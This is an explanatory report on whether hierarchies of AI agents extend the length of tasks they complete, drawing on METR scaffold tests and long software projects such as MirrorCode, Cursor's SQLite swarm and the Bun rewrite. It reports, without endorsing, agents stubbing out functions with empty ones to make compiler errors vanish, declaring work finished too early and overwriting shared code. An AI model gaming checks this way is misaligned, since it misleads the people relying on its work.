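Triframe uses its subagents in an unusual way: they choose each action together, and none is ever given a part of the project to complete. In the cinema project, the advisor might suggest checking how dates are written in the spreadsheets. Several actors would each propose a command for this, several raters would compare the proposals, and the scaffold would run only the highest-rated one. The subagents would then repeat the process for the next action. Triframe therefore checks every step, somewhat like MAKER's voting on single moves.

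METR already had results for Opus 4.5 with ReAct and GPT-5 with Triframe. Jurkovic added results for Opus 4.5 with Claude Code and GPT-5 with Codex. Opus 4.5 had a budget of 8 million tokens in each of its two scaffolds, and GPT-5 had 16 million in each of its two. He also set up the two commercial scaffolds to show the agent how many tokens it had left.

When a commercial scaffold did much worse than METR's own, he read the transcripts to see whether a technical fault was the cause. The scoring program had rejected some correct answers because they contained extra spaces or line breaks, so he rescored those runs. He also used a language model to search all the runs for cheating and reviewed the ones it flagged.

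### What the percentages mean

For Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of bootstrap samples. For GPT-5, Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%.

A bootstrap sample simulates a new experiment by drawing tasks at random from the original results, so that some tasks appear several times and others not at all. The researcher then fits both curves again and records which scaffold has the longer time horizon. Repeating this many times shows how much the outcome depends on which tasks are in the suite. If each scaffold wins about half the samples, the winner changes with the draw. By the usual 5% standard, a difference is statistically significant if one scaffold wins at least 97.5% of the samples. Triframe won 85.5%, so its lead does not meet that standard.

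These shares don't show how large a difference the test could have missed. Thomas Kwa's *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (METR, 2026) puts the usual error of a single horizon at about a factor of two in each direction. Suppose the ratio between two scaffolds' horizons is equally uncertain. A true 1.5-fold gain would then be significant only about one time in five, and a true doubling about half the time. On the same assumption, the 14.5% would correspond to a horizon about 1.45 times as long with Triframe as with Codex. The comparison is good evidence against a fivefold gain from Claude Code, but it can't rule out a gain of 50%.

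The GPT-5 result leans slightly in favour of subagents, because Triframe, the scaffold with subagents, did better than Codex, a commercial product that runs a single loop. METR's published horizon for GPT-5 probably isn't a pure single-agent figure, since METR used Triframe for its main measurement of that model.

Jurkovic also mentions preliminary measurements of the two missing combinations. Opus 4.5 seemed to do better with ReAct than with Triframe, while GPT-5 seemed to do better with Triframe. These measurements are closer to a test of subagents than either main comparison, because METR hadn't tuned either scaffold to a particular family of models. He gives no figures, but the opposite results suggest that advisors and raters help some models and hinder others. Advisors and raters also require several model calls for each action, so the agent can take fewer actions within the same budget.

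### The larger budget and the observed failures

A scaffold that uses more tokens could score lower just because it runs out of them. To check for this, Jurkovic plotted each agent's score against its token use, counting every run still going at a given point as a failure. The score of Opus 4.5 with Claude Code hadn't clearly levelled off by 8 million tokens, so he measured it again with a budget of 32 million, and the preliminary time horizon barely changed.

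The transcripts show some ways in which the commercial scaffolds may have held the models back:

- Opus 4.5 with Claude Code sometimes held on to a poor plan. In one run, it made a plan with four steps and realised only at the fourth that its solution wasn't very good. It submitted the solution anyway instead of trying another approach. Jurkovic speculates that the model is strongly inclined to tick items off a list and reluctant to untick them.
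- One task allowed only a limited number of queries to a function. In several runs, Opus 4.5 with Claude Code spent most of them through an automated script that didn't print the results, so it learned nothing from them.
- GPT-5 with Codex often ended its runs with a report to a user who didn't exist, for example offering to save the changes in Git.

The third failure suggests a mismatch between the scaffolds and the test, since people usually check in on Claude Code and Codex while they work, whereas METR's agents get no human input. Jurkovic thinks small changes, such as prompts that discourage giving up early, could moderately improve the commercial scaffolds. He also considers it plausible that GPT-5-Codex, a coding version of GPT-5, would do better with Codex than GPT-5 did, though he doubts it would more than double the time horizon.

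### What the comparison doesn't isolate

The scaffolds differ in their prompts, tools and to-do lists as well as in their use of subagents. In the Opus 4.5 comparison, a benefit from subagents could have cancelled out the harm from the to-do list, or subagents could have made no difference. Claude Code's main agent also decides whether to start any subagents, and Jurkovic doesn't report how often it did. A cleaner test would change only whether the scaffold can start subagents.

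None of the four scaffolds imposes a full planner-executor hierarchy, with a tree of tasks like HTN-Orchestrate's or a planner that does none of the work itself. Claude Code comes closest, but its subagents mainly search and plan, and the main agent can still do all the work in its own context.

Both models are also about a year old or older. Newer models may be better at directing subagents, and Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2.5 specifically to do so. As of November 22, 2026, METR's list of notes had no later scaffold comparison. METR's earlier, equally informal tests with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max also found no major improvement from the commercial scaffolds.

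METR doesn't always use the same scaffold, however. According to its results page, METR tries a new model on the small practice set, then chooses among ReAct, Triframe, Claude Code, Codex and other scaffolds. If subagents gave some model a large advantage on that set, METR could pick a scaffold that used them, and the published time horizon would include part of the gain.

Evidence from other benchmarks suggests that scaffolds can matter much more than METR found. *Mingbird* (2026), a paper about a scaffold for small models, cites a comparison by Starace of three scaffolds and five models on GAIA, in which the choice of scaffold changed a single model's score by up to 28 percentage points. If GAIA tasks followed METR's average slope, a rise from 36% to 64% would mean a time horizon nearly four times as long. But 28 points is the largest difference in the study, and it could reflect one scaffold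 that suited one model badly. The study also compared whole scaffolds, not subagents in particular.

*The Horizon Gap* (Chen et al.) goes further and concludes that the scaffold often limits the length of task an agent can complete more than the model does. But it defines a task's length as the number of actions it takes. An agent that completes twice as many actions hasn't necessarily done a task that would take a person twice as long, so this conclusion and METR's result can both be right.

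### Why METR's suite could hide a gain

METR excludes tasks that split into independent pieces, which are the tasks where a group of agents has the clearest advantage. Kim and colleagues found that groups did far worse than single agents on sequences of dependent steps, and METR's typical task, a long debugging job, is such a sequence. Orchestration could still help on these tasks through checking and fresh contexts, so a result of no difference is some evidence against those benefits, but very little evidence about the benefits of dividing work.

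The suite also has few long tasks. Cotra, who works at METR, counts 19 software tasks with estimated human times above 8 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 solved four of them in all six runs, ten in some runs and five in none. The model could therefore improve on only 15 of these tasks, and researchers would have to run different arrangements on them many times to detect a moderate gain.

The problem is worse for the models in the scaffold comparison. The estimate of a model's 50% horizon depends mostly on its results on tasks of around that length, which was about 3.5 hours for GPT-5 and 5 hours for Opus 4.5. Even a hierarchy that greatly improved results on 40-hour projects would hardly have changed these estimates.

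*Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Shared Context* (2026) shows how researchers who expect coordination to help avoid this problem. They explain that a single agent often finishes short tasks before coordination can make a difference. They therefore ran Codex with GPT-6 Astra on two programming benchmarks and kept only tasks that took it at least 15 minutes on one and 10 minutes on the other. On the first benchmark, they also excluded tasks that took over an hour, because running them repeatedly would have been impractical. These are running times, so the human times could be much longer, but the limit shows that practical constraints keep the longest tasks out of such experiments too.

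### Longer work may be easier to divide

Cotra argues that human work becomes more divisible as it gets longer, which is a reason to expect orchestration to help only on tasks longer than METR's.

A typical one-hour task, such as finding out why one test fails, is nearly impossible to divide between people. Each step depends on all the earlier ones, so it would make no sense for one person to read the error message and another to change the line of code. An eight-hour task, such as writing a simple browser game, has recognisable parts, but they keep affecting each other. For example, someone writing the rules of the game finds that they need to know how the graphics work. It is probably quickest for one person to spend the day making a hundred small decisions.

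In a month-long project to build an online shop, different people can build the checkout and the inventory page at the same time, and even a person working alone may benefit from a written design and a list of parts. Projects that take years of labor nearly always can and should be divided. Cotra allows for exceptions, such as a mathematician who spends a year on one hard conjecture, but suspects that most very long software projects are collections of tasks that take a few weeks each.

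In the extreme version of this argument, agents that consistently completed 80-hour tasks could make continuous progress on projects of any size. Managing agents would divide up the current goal, other agents would each complete a part, and all of them would keep records good enough that no agent needed to understand the whole project. The longest possible task would then depend on the budget rather than the model's time horizon.

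If "consistently" means an 80% success rate on 80-hour tasks, METR's average slope implies a 50% horizon of about 400 hours. That is ten times the roughly one-week (40-hour) horizon that The Information reported for recent models. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, models would reach 400 hours in about another year.

Even with an 80% success rate on each part, a project with twelve 80-hour parts would succeed only 7% of the time if every part had to be right on the first attempt. If agents could detect every failed part and retry it once, the project's success rate would rise to 61%. Cotra's argument depends on reliable checking as well as on divisible work.

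### The work of dividing the work

Cotra doubts that the extreme version fully works. Even projects with careful records benefit when everyone has an intuitive sense of the bigger picture, which written tasks don't fully capture. She suggests that dividing a six-month project precisely enough for people without this understanding to carry it out might itself be a two-month task.

Six months of work is about 1,000 hours and two months of planning is about 333, so the planner would need a far longer time horizon than the workers' 80 hours. If planning always took a third as long as the project, an agent limited to 80 hours could plan a project of at most 240 hours.

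Another layer of planners would help only if planning can be divided too. At the same ratio, dividing the 333 hours of planning would take 111 hours, and dividing those would take 37, which one agent could manage. The total would be acceptable, at about 480 hours of planning for 1,000 hours of work. But planning a large program is largely deciding how the parts fit together, and those decisions affect one another. Planning therefore seems more like the browser game than the online shop, and may be among the hardest parts of the project to divide.

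However, the work doesn't have to be divided so cleanly from the start. Human teams begin with a rough plan and correct it when parts don't fit, and HTN-Orchestrate and PORCHESTRA let agents do something similar. Cotra also points out that because agents are cheaper and more patient than people, they could do far more documentation and task tracking than any human team would tolerate. She thinks the approach might work well for many software projects, but was unsure how far it would go over the following months.

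She argues from how people organise work and offers no measurements. People on a team notice when an instruction makes no sense and ask about it. The agents that Shekkizhar and colleagues studied accepted each other's false claims without checking them, so work that people divide well may be harder to divide among agents.

### Solo time and team time

If long projects are collections of shorter ones, the time one person would need is a poor measure of their difficulty. Tom Cunningham, also at METR, gives the example of counting how often *Anna Karenina* mentions a horse. This might take one person ten hours, but 300 people could split the pages and finish in a minute or two. He proposes measuring difficulty by the calendar time a large team would need. Cotra calls this "team time" and one person's working time "solo time".

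In the simplest case, everyone is equally skilled and communication costs nothing. Let *W* be the total hours of work, *N* the number of people, and *C* the length of the longest chain of steps in which each has to wait for the one before. Sensible scheduling then gives a team time between these limits:

max(C, W/N) ≤ team time ≤ C + W/N

As the team grows, *W*/*N* shrinks toward zero and the team time approaches *C*.

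Two hypothetical projects each take 1,000 hours of work. In the first, a chain of cinemas wants to import ticket sales from 24 systems. One person needs 20 hours to design a common format, 40 hours to write each of the 24 importers and 20 hours to test them together. In the second, something corrupts the chain's attendance figures every few weeks. Finding the cause takes 25 investigations of 40 hours each, and nobody can tell what to investigate next until the current one is finished.

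| Project | One person | Team of 6 | Team of 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 separate importers | 1,000 hours | 200 hours | 80 hours |
| 25 successive investigations | 1,000 hours | 1,000 hours | 1,000 hours |

The two projects are equally difficult when measured by solo time, but a team of 24 would need two working weeks for the first and about six months for the second. Real teams would take longer because their members have to communicate, but the second project would still take longer than the first.

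Whether orchestration extends the length of tasks a model can complete therefore depends partly on how length is measured. A group of agents that finished the importers would have completed a 1,000-hour task in solo time but only an 80-hour task in team time. A single agent might also finish them by writing one importer after another, with a fresh context for each. That would take longer but need no hierarchy, so even a very long solo time doesn't show that several agents were necessary.

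Team time also has a weakness as a measure for agents, because it doesn't show whether they can hand work over in sequence as well as in parallel. If each of the 25 investigations ended with a clear written result, a new agent could take over after every 40 hours, even though the team time would still be 1,000 hours. Handovers would fail if success depended on an understanding that nobody could write down. For a hierarchy, the longest stretch of work that can't be handed over may therefore matter more than solo time or team time.

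Cotra says that solo time and team time have been very similar on METR's suite so far because its tasks range from a second to perhaps 20 hours. On longer tasks, the two could diverge rapidly. Suppose a model's horizon in team time doubled twice, from 20 hours to 80. For projects like the importers, its horizon in solo time would grow from 20 hours to 1,000 over the same period, which is between five and six doublings. A chart in solo time would bend sharply upward even though progress in team time was steady. Cotra expects this bend to start at about the present level if Cunningham is right, which would make it very hard to set an upper limit on what agents could do by the end of 2026.

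Measuring how long a team takes to complete a task would be difficult. Hiring 24 programmers for two weeks would cost at least as much as hiring one for six months. The result would also depend on how well the team worked together. METR would probably have to estimate most team times, as it already does for most of its long tasks.

Cunningham has since surveyed other measures in *Metrics of Agent Ability* (METR, July 2026), which doesn't cover team time. All the measures in the survey depend on how an agent's score changes with spending, and half also compare the agent with people. One of these, the "expenditure horizon", is the largest budget at which an agent still does at least as well as a person with the same budget. It would include the cost of all the computation a group of agents used, which solo time and team time don't. But it wouldn't distinguish the importers from the investigations,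 since both would cost 1,000 hours of wages.

The distinction already matters for interpreting large projects. METR (2026) states in its *June 2026 Progress Report* that current agents can recreate complex programs that would take people weeks. Those weeks are how long one person would take working alone, and a team could take much less time on a program with many separate functions.

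## Software projects that ran for days

The best evidence that agents can recreate programs that would take a person weeks to write comes from MirrorCode, a benchmark that Epoch AI and METR released in 2026. In each task, an agent must rebuild a command-line program without seeing its source code. The agent can run the original on any input and read its documentation and some example tests. The copy must exactly match the original's output on hundreds or thousands of tests, about a third of which the agent has never seen.

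The hidden tests stop an agent from passing with a table of memorised answers. Scoring also happens in a separate environment without the original program, so the copy can't call it. When the researchers told agents to cheat, none succeeded.

### One loop for weeks of work

Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* gives the example of gotree, a toolkit for working with evolutionary trees that has about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt it in 14 hours for $251. The best copies failed one of 2,001 tests, for a rarely used command, so strictly speaking they didn't solve the task. Epoch AI estimates that a human engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks, or 80 to 680 working hours.

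A single agent did this work. Epoch AI describes the scaffold as a simple ReAct loop with compaction, a command line, a file editor and a tool for running the visible tests. It has no planner or subagents. MirrorCode is evidence that a lone agent can complete some tasks that are far longer than METR's time horizons suggest. It also makes the case for hierarchy harder to prove, because when a group of agents finishes weeks of human work, one agent might also have been able to do it.

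A run on one of the largest MirrorCode tasks lasted 19 days and cost $2,600. Epoch AI cites it as an example of its large budgets, not as a success. The run cost about $6 an hour, compared with $18 an hour for gotree, so running time is a poor guide even to how much computation an agent uses.

In the MirrorCode paper's overall results, quoted in *Import AI 466* (Clark, 2026), agents produced at least one perfect copy of 17 of the 25 programs, and a copy that passed more than 99% of the tests for four others. They struggled most with ruff, which checks and formats Python code. These are the best results from many attempts by several models, so they don't show that any one model has a 50% success rate on tasks this long.

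At launch, Opus 4.7 led with a solve rate of 56%, compared with 44% for GPT-5.5 and 32% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*. These scores appear to include the small programs, which all the tested models could rebuild reliably. Epoch AI's regularly updated leaderboard covers only the 15 medium and large programs, each written in two programming languages, and allows three attempts of up to 10 billion tokens and seven days. Its scores can't be compared directly with those in the paper.

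The accounts also differ on the largest programs. The Decoder reports that no model solved any of them, while the paper says Opus 4.7 successfully rebuilt pkl, a configuration language with 61,000 lines of code. The paper may count near-perfect copies as successes, as Epoch AI does with gotree.

The models had probably seen the original programs' code during training, because most of it is public. Epoch AI checked for signs of memorisation and found that agents rebuilt several programs that showed no such signs and failed to rebuild some that did. Memorisation alone therefore doesn't explain the results, although Epoch AI can't rule out that it helped.

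Gotree is also probably easier to divide among programmers than most projects of its length. Its commands share some code for reading trees, but a programmer could write many of them one after another, like the cinema chain's importers in the previous section. A team might therefore finish it in far less than 2 to 17 weeks.

### Two card games from a simple loop

METR (2026) reported a similar result in March. A researcher was looking for tasks that current agents couldn't do and asked Claude Opus 4.6 to recreate two computer card games, Slay the Spire and Balatro, as text programs. The agent ran in a ReAct loop with internet access and a limit of 60 million tokens. Its context window was only 64,000 tokens, and the scaffold compacted the context when it was 75% full. The researcher had simplified the games considerably, for example by including only one of Slay the Spire's four characters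 and one of Balatro's 15 decks.

Both programs were mostly playable. The Slay the Spire run cost about $20 and the Balatro run about $6. The researcher played each for around two hours and found many faults. In Slay the Spire, some enemies behaved wrongly, many events were missing and the map was hard to use. In Balatro, some cards and vouchers didn't work. He used the second Balatro attempt because the first had a clumsy interface, which he blamed partly on his own instructions.

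He estimated that he would need 2 to 8 weeks to reach the same quality, though some of his colleagues thought a person could do it faster. With a 12-hour horizon for Opus 4.6 and an average slope, METR's formula gives a 16% chance of success on a two-week task and 6% on an eight-week task. Two successes are too few to prove the formula wrong, especially since the researcher had no fixed pass mark. But together with MirrorCode, they suggest that a single agent's horizon is much longer for rebuilding well-documented software than for METR's usual tasks.

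Opus 4.6 did much worse when the researcher asked for all the features of both games. The first attempt at Balatro was unplayable, and Slay the Spire had obvious flaws in how the game progressed. In July, he examined the simplified Slay the Spire more closely and found further problems that an experienced player would notice. In his experience, agents' work often looks good at first but worse on closer inspection. Several of the projects below were tested much less thoroughly relative to their size.

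### Cursor's search for a structure

Cursor's browser project also began with a single agent. In *Towards self-driving codebases*, Lin recounts asking Claude Opus 4.5 to write a detailed plan for a browser and then repeatedly telling it to keep going. The agent lost track of its work, announced success far too early and got stuck on difficult details.

Lin also changed the model, so this doesn't clearly show that one agent wasn't enough. GPT-5.1 and later GPT-5.2 followed instructions more precisely, and with them the scaffold could build a simple browser that didn't support JavaScript, the language behind most interactive web pages. Lin added more agents mainly for speed. He expected one agent to take far too long to build a complete browser, and he wanted to know whether ten times the computation would produce ten times the useful work.

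In the first multi-agent design, all agents had equal roles. Each checked a shared file to see what the others were doing, claimed a task and updated the file. A lock was meant to let only one agent change the file at a time. In January 2026, Lin reported in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that agents held the lock too long, forgot to release it or changed the file without it. Twenty agents did about as much work as two or three would have done without waiting for the lock.

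Replacing the lock with a system that rejected outdated changes made the scaffold more reliable, but the agents still chose small, safe changes and avoided hard ones. None took responsibility for making the whole browser work.

Lin then gave the agents different roles. A planner wrote the plan, an executor assigned tasks to workers and made sure the plan was carried out, and a judge decided after each round whether another was necessary. Coordination improved, but the slowest worker held up each round, and agents that had gone in the wrong direction could continue until the next round.

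Lin next removed the separate planner and judge and let the executor plan continuously. The executor had to plan, explore, assign tasks, review code, edit it and decide when the project was finished. It sometimes paused for no reason, did the work itself, or declared the project complete too early. Lin concluded that the executor had too many roles. This supports the earlier suggestion that a planner should do none of the work itself, though Lin made several changes at once and didn't measure drift.

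In the final design, a main planner is responsible for the whole request and writes no code. It can hand parts of the project to subplanners, which can do the same. Each worker completes one task in its own copy of the code, then sends its planner a report that includes concerns, unexpected findings and departures from the instructions. The cinema's planner could have learned about the refunds from reports like these.

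Lin also removed an integrator, an agent that checked and combined the workers' output, because hundreds of workers had to wait for it. Requiring every saved change to be error-free also caused delays, because one small mistake could stop the whole project while many agents tried to fix it and overwrote each other's repairs. He decided to accept a small, steady number of errors and have an agent clean up the code before a release.

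Even with the hierarchy, Lin wrote in January, agents still needed periodic fresh starts to keep from drifting or focusing too narrowly. The scaffold also included instructions to rewrite notes instead of adding to them, summaries of full contexts and reminders of the goal. Because these measures were used together, it is impossible to tell how much the separate planners contributed.

### Whether the browser worked

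The browser agents ran for close to a week without human intervention and wrote more than a million lines of code. Hundreds worked at once, and at their peak they saved about 1,000 changes an hour.

At first, outsiders could confirm very little about the project. Willison (2026) notes in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that when Cursor announced it, its automated checks were failing and the published code had no build instructions. Cursor soon added instructions, and Willison used them to build the browser on his own computer. Google's home page looked mostly right, but the buttons had the wrong style and a huge plus sign appeared near one of them. His own website was readable, with a few punctuation marks displayed incorrectly.

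Willison took these obvious mistakes as a sign that the agents hadn't simply put a new window around an existing browser engine. His inference is reasonable, but it doesn't show how much of the code was original. Lin acknowledges that the agents used some outside libraries for work they could have done themselves, although they were told to build the browser from scratch. For a later run, he listed the libraries they must not use. He doesn't say what share of the first browser's functions depended on outside code.

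*Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Michael Truell, Cursor's chief executive, said the browser "kind of works". In July, Lin called it a proof of concept that fell far short of polished software. The project shows that hundreds of agents can work on the same program for a week and still have something that runs. It gives no success rate, and a million lines of code is a poor measure of how long the work would take a person, because agents can write far more code than a task needs.

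### The same models in two hierarchies

Cursor tested its next long project more strictly. In *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, Lin describes how groups of agents rebuilt SQLite, a widely used database program, from its 835-page manual, without internet access, source code or a copy of the program to run. Lin scored the results with millions of database queries from a test collection that the agents didn't know about.

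Lin ran an old and a new version of Cursor's scaffold with the same models and amount of time. The new version had shared design documents, several kinds of review and a neutral agent that settled conflicting edits. After four hours, its databases answered 73 to 85% of the queries correctly, compared with 11 to 77% for the old version. All four model combinations he tried with the new version eventually reached 100%.

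The difference was largest with the model Grok 4.5. Under the old scaffold, its agents saved 68,000 changes in two hours, about 70 times as many as under the new one. Most of this work was wasted. The agents ran into more than 70,000 editing conflicts before Lin paused the run, compared with fewer than 1,000 in four hours under the new scaffold. Under the old scaffold, they also built three separate packages for SQL, the database query language, because the planners had no information about each other's work.

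Both versions eventually passed every test when Claude Fable 5 was the planner and Cursor's cheaper Composer 2.5 was used for the workers. The old version took 64,305 lines of code and the new one took 9,908. For this pair of models, better coordination produced a shorter program and saved time, but the task could be completed without it.

These runs are good evidence that a hierarchy's design matters and that a bad design can waste most of the agents' work. But both versions were hierarchies, so the new one's lead doesn't show that it would have beaten a single agent. Lin suspects that groups do well mainly because planners and workers each need to keep less in context, and only secondarily because they work in parallel. Testing this would require a comparison with a single agent, which the experiment didn't include.

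The new scaffold didn't suit every model either. GPT-5.6 Sol got into runaway spirals that Lin hadn't seen with other models, apparently because it reacted more strongly to literal or emphasised wording. He replaced it with GPT-5.5 instead of adjusting the instructions for one model.

Cost depended heavily on the choice of models. The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* reports a cost of $1,339 with Claude Opus 4.8 as planner and Composer workers, and $10,565 with GPT-5.5 in both roles. A hierarchy can save money by using an expensive model for planning and a cheap one for everything else. This advantage is separate from extending the length of task that one model can complete.

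### Sixteen agents without a manager

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes a February 2026 project that used many agents but no hierarchy. Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 write a compiler, a program that translates code written in the programming language C into instructions a computer can run. The goal was for it to compile the Linux operating system.

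Each agent ran in an endless loop of sessions. It started each session with an empty context in a copy of the project, read the notes and progress files, and chose a task. It claimed the task by creating a small text file named after the task. If two agents claimed the same task, Git accepted only the first claim and the second agent had to choose another. When an agent finished, it merged its work with everyone else's and removed its claim.

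Locks worked here although they had failed at Cursor. One likely reason is that Carlini's agents locked individual tasks, whereas Cursor's agents all had to wait for the same coordination file. Carlini's agents also had hundreds of failing tests to choose from, so they could find useful work without a planner. Some agents had special roles, such as removing duplicate code, speeding up the compiler or writing documentation.

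The agents used nearly 2,000 sessions over two weeks and cost just under $20,000 in total. Their compiler has 100,000 lines of code, passes 99% of most compiler test suites and can build a working version of Linux for three types of processor. It also compiles several large programs and the video game Doom. Willison (2026) reports in *The Claude C Compiler* that Chris Lattner, who created major compiler software, reviewed the code and was generally impressed.

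Carlini spent most of his effort on the tests and the agents' environment. He kept test output short so that it wouldn't fill the agents' contexts, and let them run a random 1% or 10% of the tests because they would otherwise spend hours running all of them. Toward the end, new features often broke old ones, so he added automatic checks to stop such changes.

The agents got stuck when they moved from separate tests to compiling the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. This was one large task, and adding agents no longer helped because all 16 found the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes.

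Carlini solved this with a new test that compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC, an established C compiler, and a random selection with the agents' compiler. If the kernel then failed, the agents' compiler had compiled some of its files incorrectly, and an agent could narrow down the fault by compiling some of those files with GCC instead. This let each agent look for different bugs in different files.

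A person made this decision, which is the kind a planner would have to make. The solution also depended on having a working compiler to compare against. A planner agent might have found the same solution, but this project provides no evidence of that.

The compiler still has significant limitations. It relies on GCC for an early stage of starting Linux on ordinary PC processors, because the agents' own code for that stage was more than 60 kilobytes and Linux allows only 32. Its assembler and linker, which turn a compiler's output into a finished program, were still unreliable. The programs it produces run more slowly than GCC's, even when GCC's optimizations are turned off. Carlini tried hard to fix several of these problems but didn't fully succeed, and he concluded that the project had nearly reached the limit of the model's abilities.

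The model made a large difference. Carlini has used the compiler project to test every Claude 4 model. Opus 4.5 was the first to build a compiler that passed large test suites, but the compiler couldn't compile any large real programs. Opus 4.6 built one that could. Carlini doesn't separate the effect of the better model from that of any changes to the scaffold.

### One engineer and up to 64 agents

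In May 2026, Jarred Sumner rewrote Bun, widely used software for running and building JavaScript programs, in the programming language Rust. He had originally written it in Zig, and he switched because Rust's compiler rejects many of the memory errors that had caused Bun to crash. Sumner (2026) estimates in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that a small team of engineers would have needed a year to move its 535,496 lines of code. He mostly used an early version of Claude Fable 5. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun.

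Sumner ran about 50 workflows over 11 days. A workflow is a program that repeatedly starts agents on the next item in a list, so these workflows formed a hierarchy with much of its structure fixed in advance. They went through the project in stages:

1. Agents wrote a guide for translating Zig into Rust and a table showing how long the program needs to keep each piece of data in memory.
2. They translated three files as a trial, then all 1,448.
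3. They fixed about 16,000 errors that the Rust compiler reported.
4. They got Bun's individual commands to start.
5. They fixed failing tests until Bun passed its whole test suite on six combinations of operating system and processor.

In most stages, one agent made a change, two others reviewed it, and a fourth applied their corrections. The reviewers had separate contexts, so they saw the change but couldn't be persuaded by the first agent's reasoning. They also had instructions to assume that the code was wrong. In one case, they found that code that had compiled without errors would release the same memory twice.

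At the peak, 64 agents worked at once. They soon interfered with each other's work. One temporarily removed unfinished changes from the shared code, another restored them, and a third reset everything. Sumner banned the commands responsible and divided the agents among four copies of the project. Later, agents made compiler errors disappear by replacing the affected functions with empty ones. He told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and the problem stopped within hours.

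Sumner spent about three hours discussing the translation rules with Claude before coding began. For most of the 11 days, he read the agents' output and, when something went wrong, preferred to have Claude change the workflows rather than correct the code himself. The project therefore shows what a group of agents can do with a supervisor who knows the software extremely well. Without supervision, the agents might have filled the program with empty functions.

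The Rust version of Bun is the most mature of these projects. Bun's test suite contains about a million checks and is written in TypeScript, so the same tests worked for both versions. Sumner says that Claude Code has used the Rust version since June 17, and that it starts slightly faster on Linux but barely anyone noticed the change. Willison examined his own copy of Claude Code and found a Bun version number newer than the latest official release, which supports the claim that Claude Code uses the Rust version. The Decoder puts the cost of the port at about $165,000.

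Sumner's estimate of a year is what Cotra calls team time, so one person would need several years. But translating existing code is unusually easy to divide. The original program already defined how Bun should behave and how the parts fit together, and each of its 1,448 files could go to a different agent. The compiler errors were harder to divide because one cause could affect many files. Another workflow had to remove circular links between parts of the program before agents could work through the errors in parallel.

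### The projects side by side

The table leaves out Balatro, which METR's researcher ran in the same way as Slay the Spire.

| Project | Agents | Hierarchy | Running time | Cost | Human help | Outside test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gotree | 1 | None | 14 hours | $251 | None during the run | Partly hidden tests | Passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests |
| Slay the Spire | 1 | None | Not reported | About $20 | Simplified the game | A researcher played it | Mostly playable, many faults |
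| Browser | Hundreds | Planners and workers | About a week | Trillions of tokens | Changed instructions between runs | Willison tried it | Shows pages with visible mistakes |
| SQLite | Many | Planners and workers | 4 hours to reach 73–85% | $1,339 to $10,565 | Designed the coordination rules | Hidden queries | Passed every test |
| C compiler | 16 | None | 2 weeks | Just under $20,000 | Wrote tests, divided the kernel work | Compiler tests, real programs | Builds Linux with some help from GCC |
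| Bun | Up to 64 | Fixed workflows | 11 days | About $165,000 | One engineer supervised throughout | Existing test suite | In use in Claude Code |

All six projects started with an unusually exact description of the result. The browser agents worked from published web standards, and the SQLite agents worked from a manual. Every project reproduced something that already existed, except the browser, which was a well-known kind of program. The agents rarely had to decide what the software was for or which features users would want.

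In the gotree, C compiler and Bun projects, agents could run large automatic test suites. These gave them an objective way to find mistakes, and in the earlier calculations dividing a task helped most when agents had one. Each failing test or compiler error was also a ready-made subtask that any free agent could take. Carlini's agents stopped making progress when their work no longer came in such pieces. Cotra's argument that agents could divide many large software projects is therefore most plausible for projects with such tests and subtasks.

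But exact specifications and tests help a single agent too. The gotree agent could run the original program whenever it was unsure and check its work against the visible tests. With this help, one agent loop completed weeks of human work, so the specifications and tests may explain much of what the larger groups achieved.

### What a single agent might have done

None of the many-agent projects included a comparison run by a single agent with the same model, instructions and budget. Cursor's first browser attempt comes closest, but it used a different model and a much simpler scaffold. Lin also ran Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 "on their own" on SQLite. He seems to mean that one model filled every role in the group, because he presents the code from the Opus run as the group's output. He graded those runs only informally.

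Cursor's *Expanding our long-running agents research preview* (2026) quotes a customer, a developer who gave the same bug to an ordinary agent and to Cursor's long-running version, which uses several agents that check each other's work. Both used Codex 5.3. The ordinary agent fixed the bug fairly quickly, while the long-running version also fixed similar bugs and wrote more tests. This suggests that the long-running version worked more thoroughly, but the evidence is a single short task described in a promotional post.

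A fair comparison for the C compiler would be easy to design, because no agent managed the others and every session already started with an empty context. One agent in the same loop could work through the same 2,000 sessions, one after another, for about the same money. It would need up to 32 weeks instead of two, but it would have no conflicting edits to merge. If it produced an equally good compiler, the other 15 agents would only have saved time. Lyu and colleagues' smaller experiment, which included a compiler, suggests this outcome, since subagents improved the programs sooner but had no advantage at equal cost.

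A group of agents that does in two weeks what one agent could do in 32 weeks hasn't extended the time horizon, but the time saved can determine whether a project gets done. Few companies would wait 32 weeks for a compiler, and Sumner rejected the idea of spending a year on Bun without improvements for users.

These projects also lack success rates. Carlini, Lin and Sumner each report on their own company's models or tools, and they published projects that had produced something impressive. They also changed their tests, instructions or scaffolds along the way. Measuring a 50% horizon requires repeated attempts with a fixed setup, with failures counted. MirrorCode's leaderboard comes closer, with three attempts at each task, but it tests only single agents.

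SQLite would be the most practical place to run the missing comparison. The specification is fixed, the tests are hidden, and the cheapest group cost $1,339. Researchers could give the same budget to a single agent that restarts from its files whenever it stops improving. Both arrangements should use one model, so that cheaper workers wouldn't affect the result. Researchers would need several runs of each, with enough time for the single agent, which is slower, to spend its budget. If every run eventually passed all the tests, as Cursor's new groups did, the task would be too easy to show a difference in the length of task each arrangement can complete, and they would need a larger program.

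## Open-ended goals pursued for days or weeks

The agents in those software projects could test whether their programs worked, but many long jobs have no such test. Suppose the cinema asks its agents to increase attendance over the autumn. If fewer people come in the third week, the cause could be the films, the weather or a mistake the agents made in the second week, and the agents can't run a test to find out which. They also have to interpret the goal, such as whether free tickets count. Other people also react to what the agents do. Customers might ask for discounts, and a rival cinema might lower its prices.

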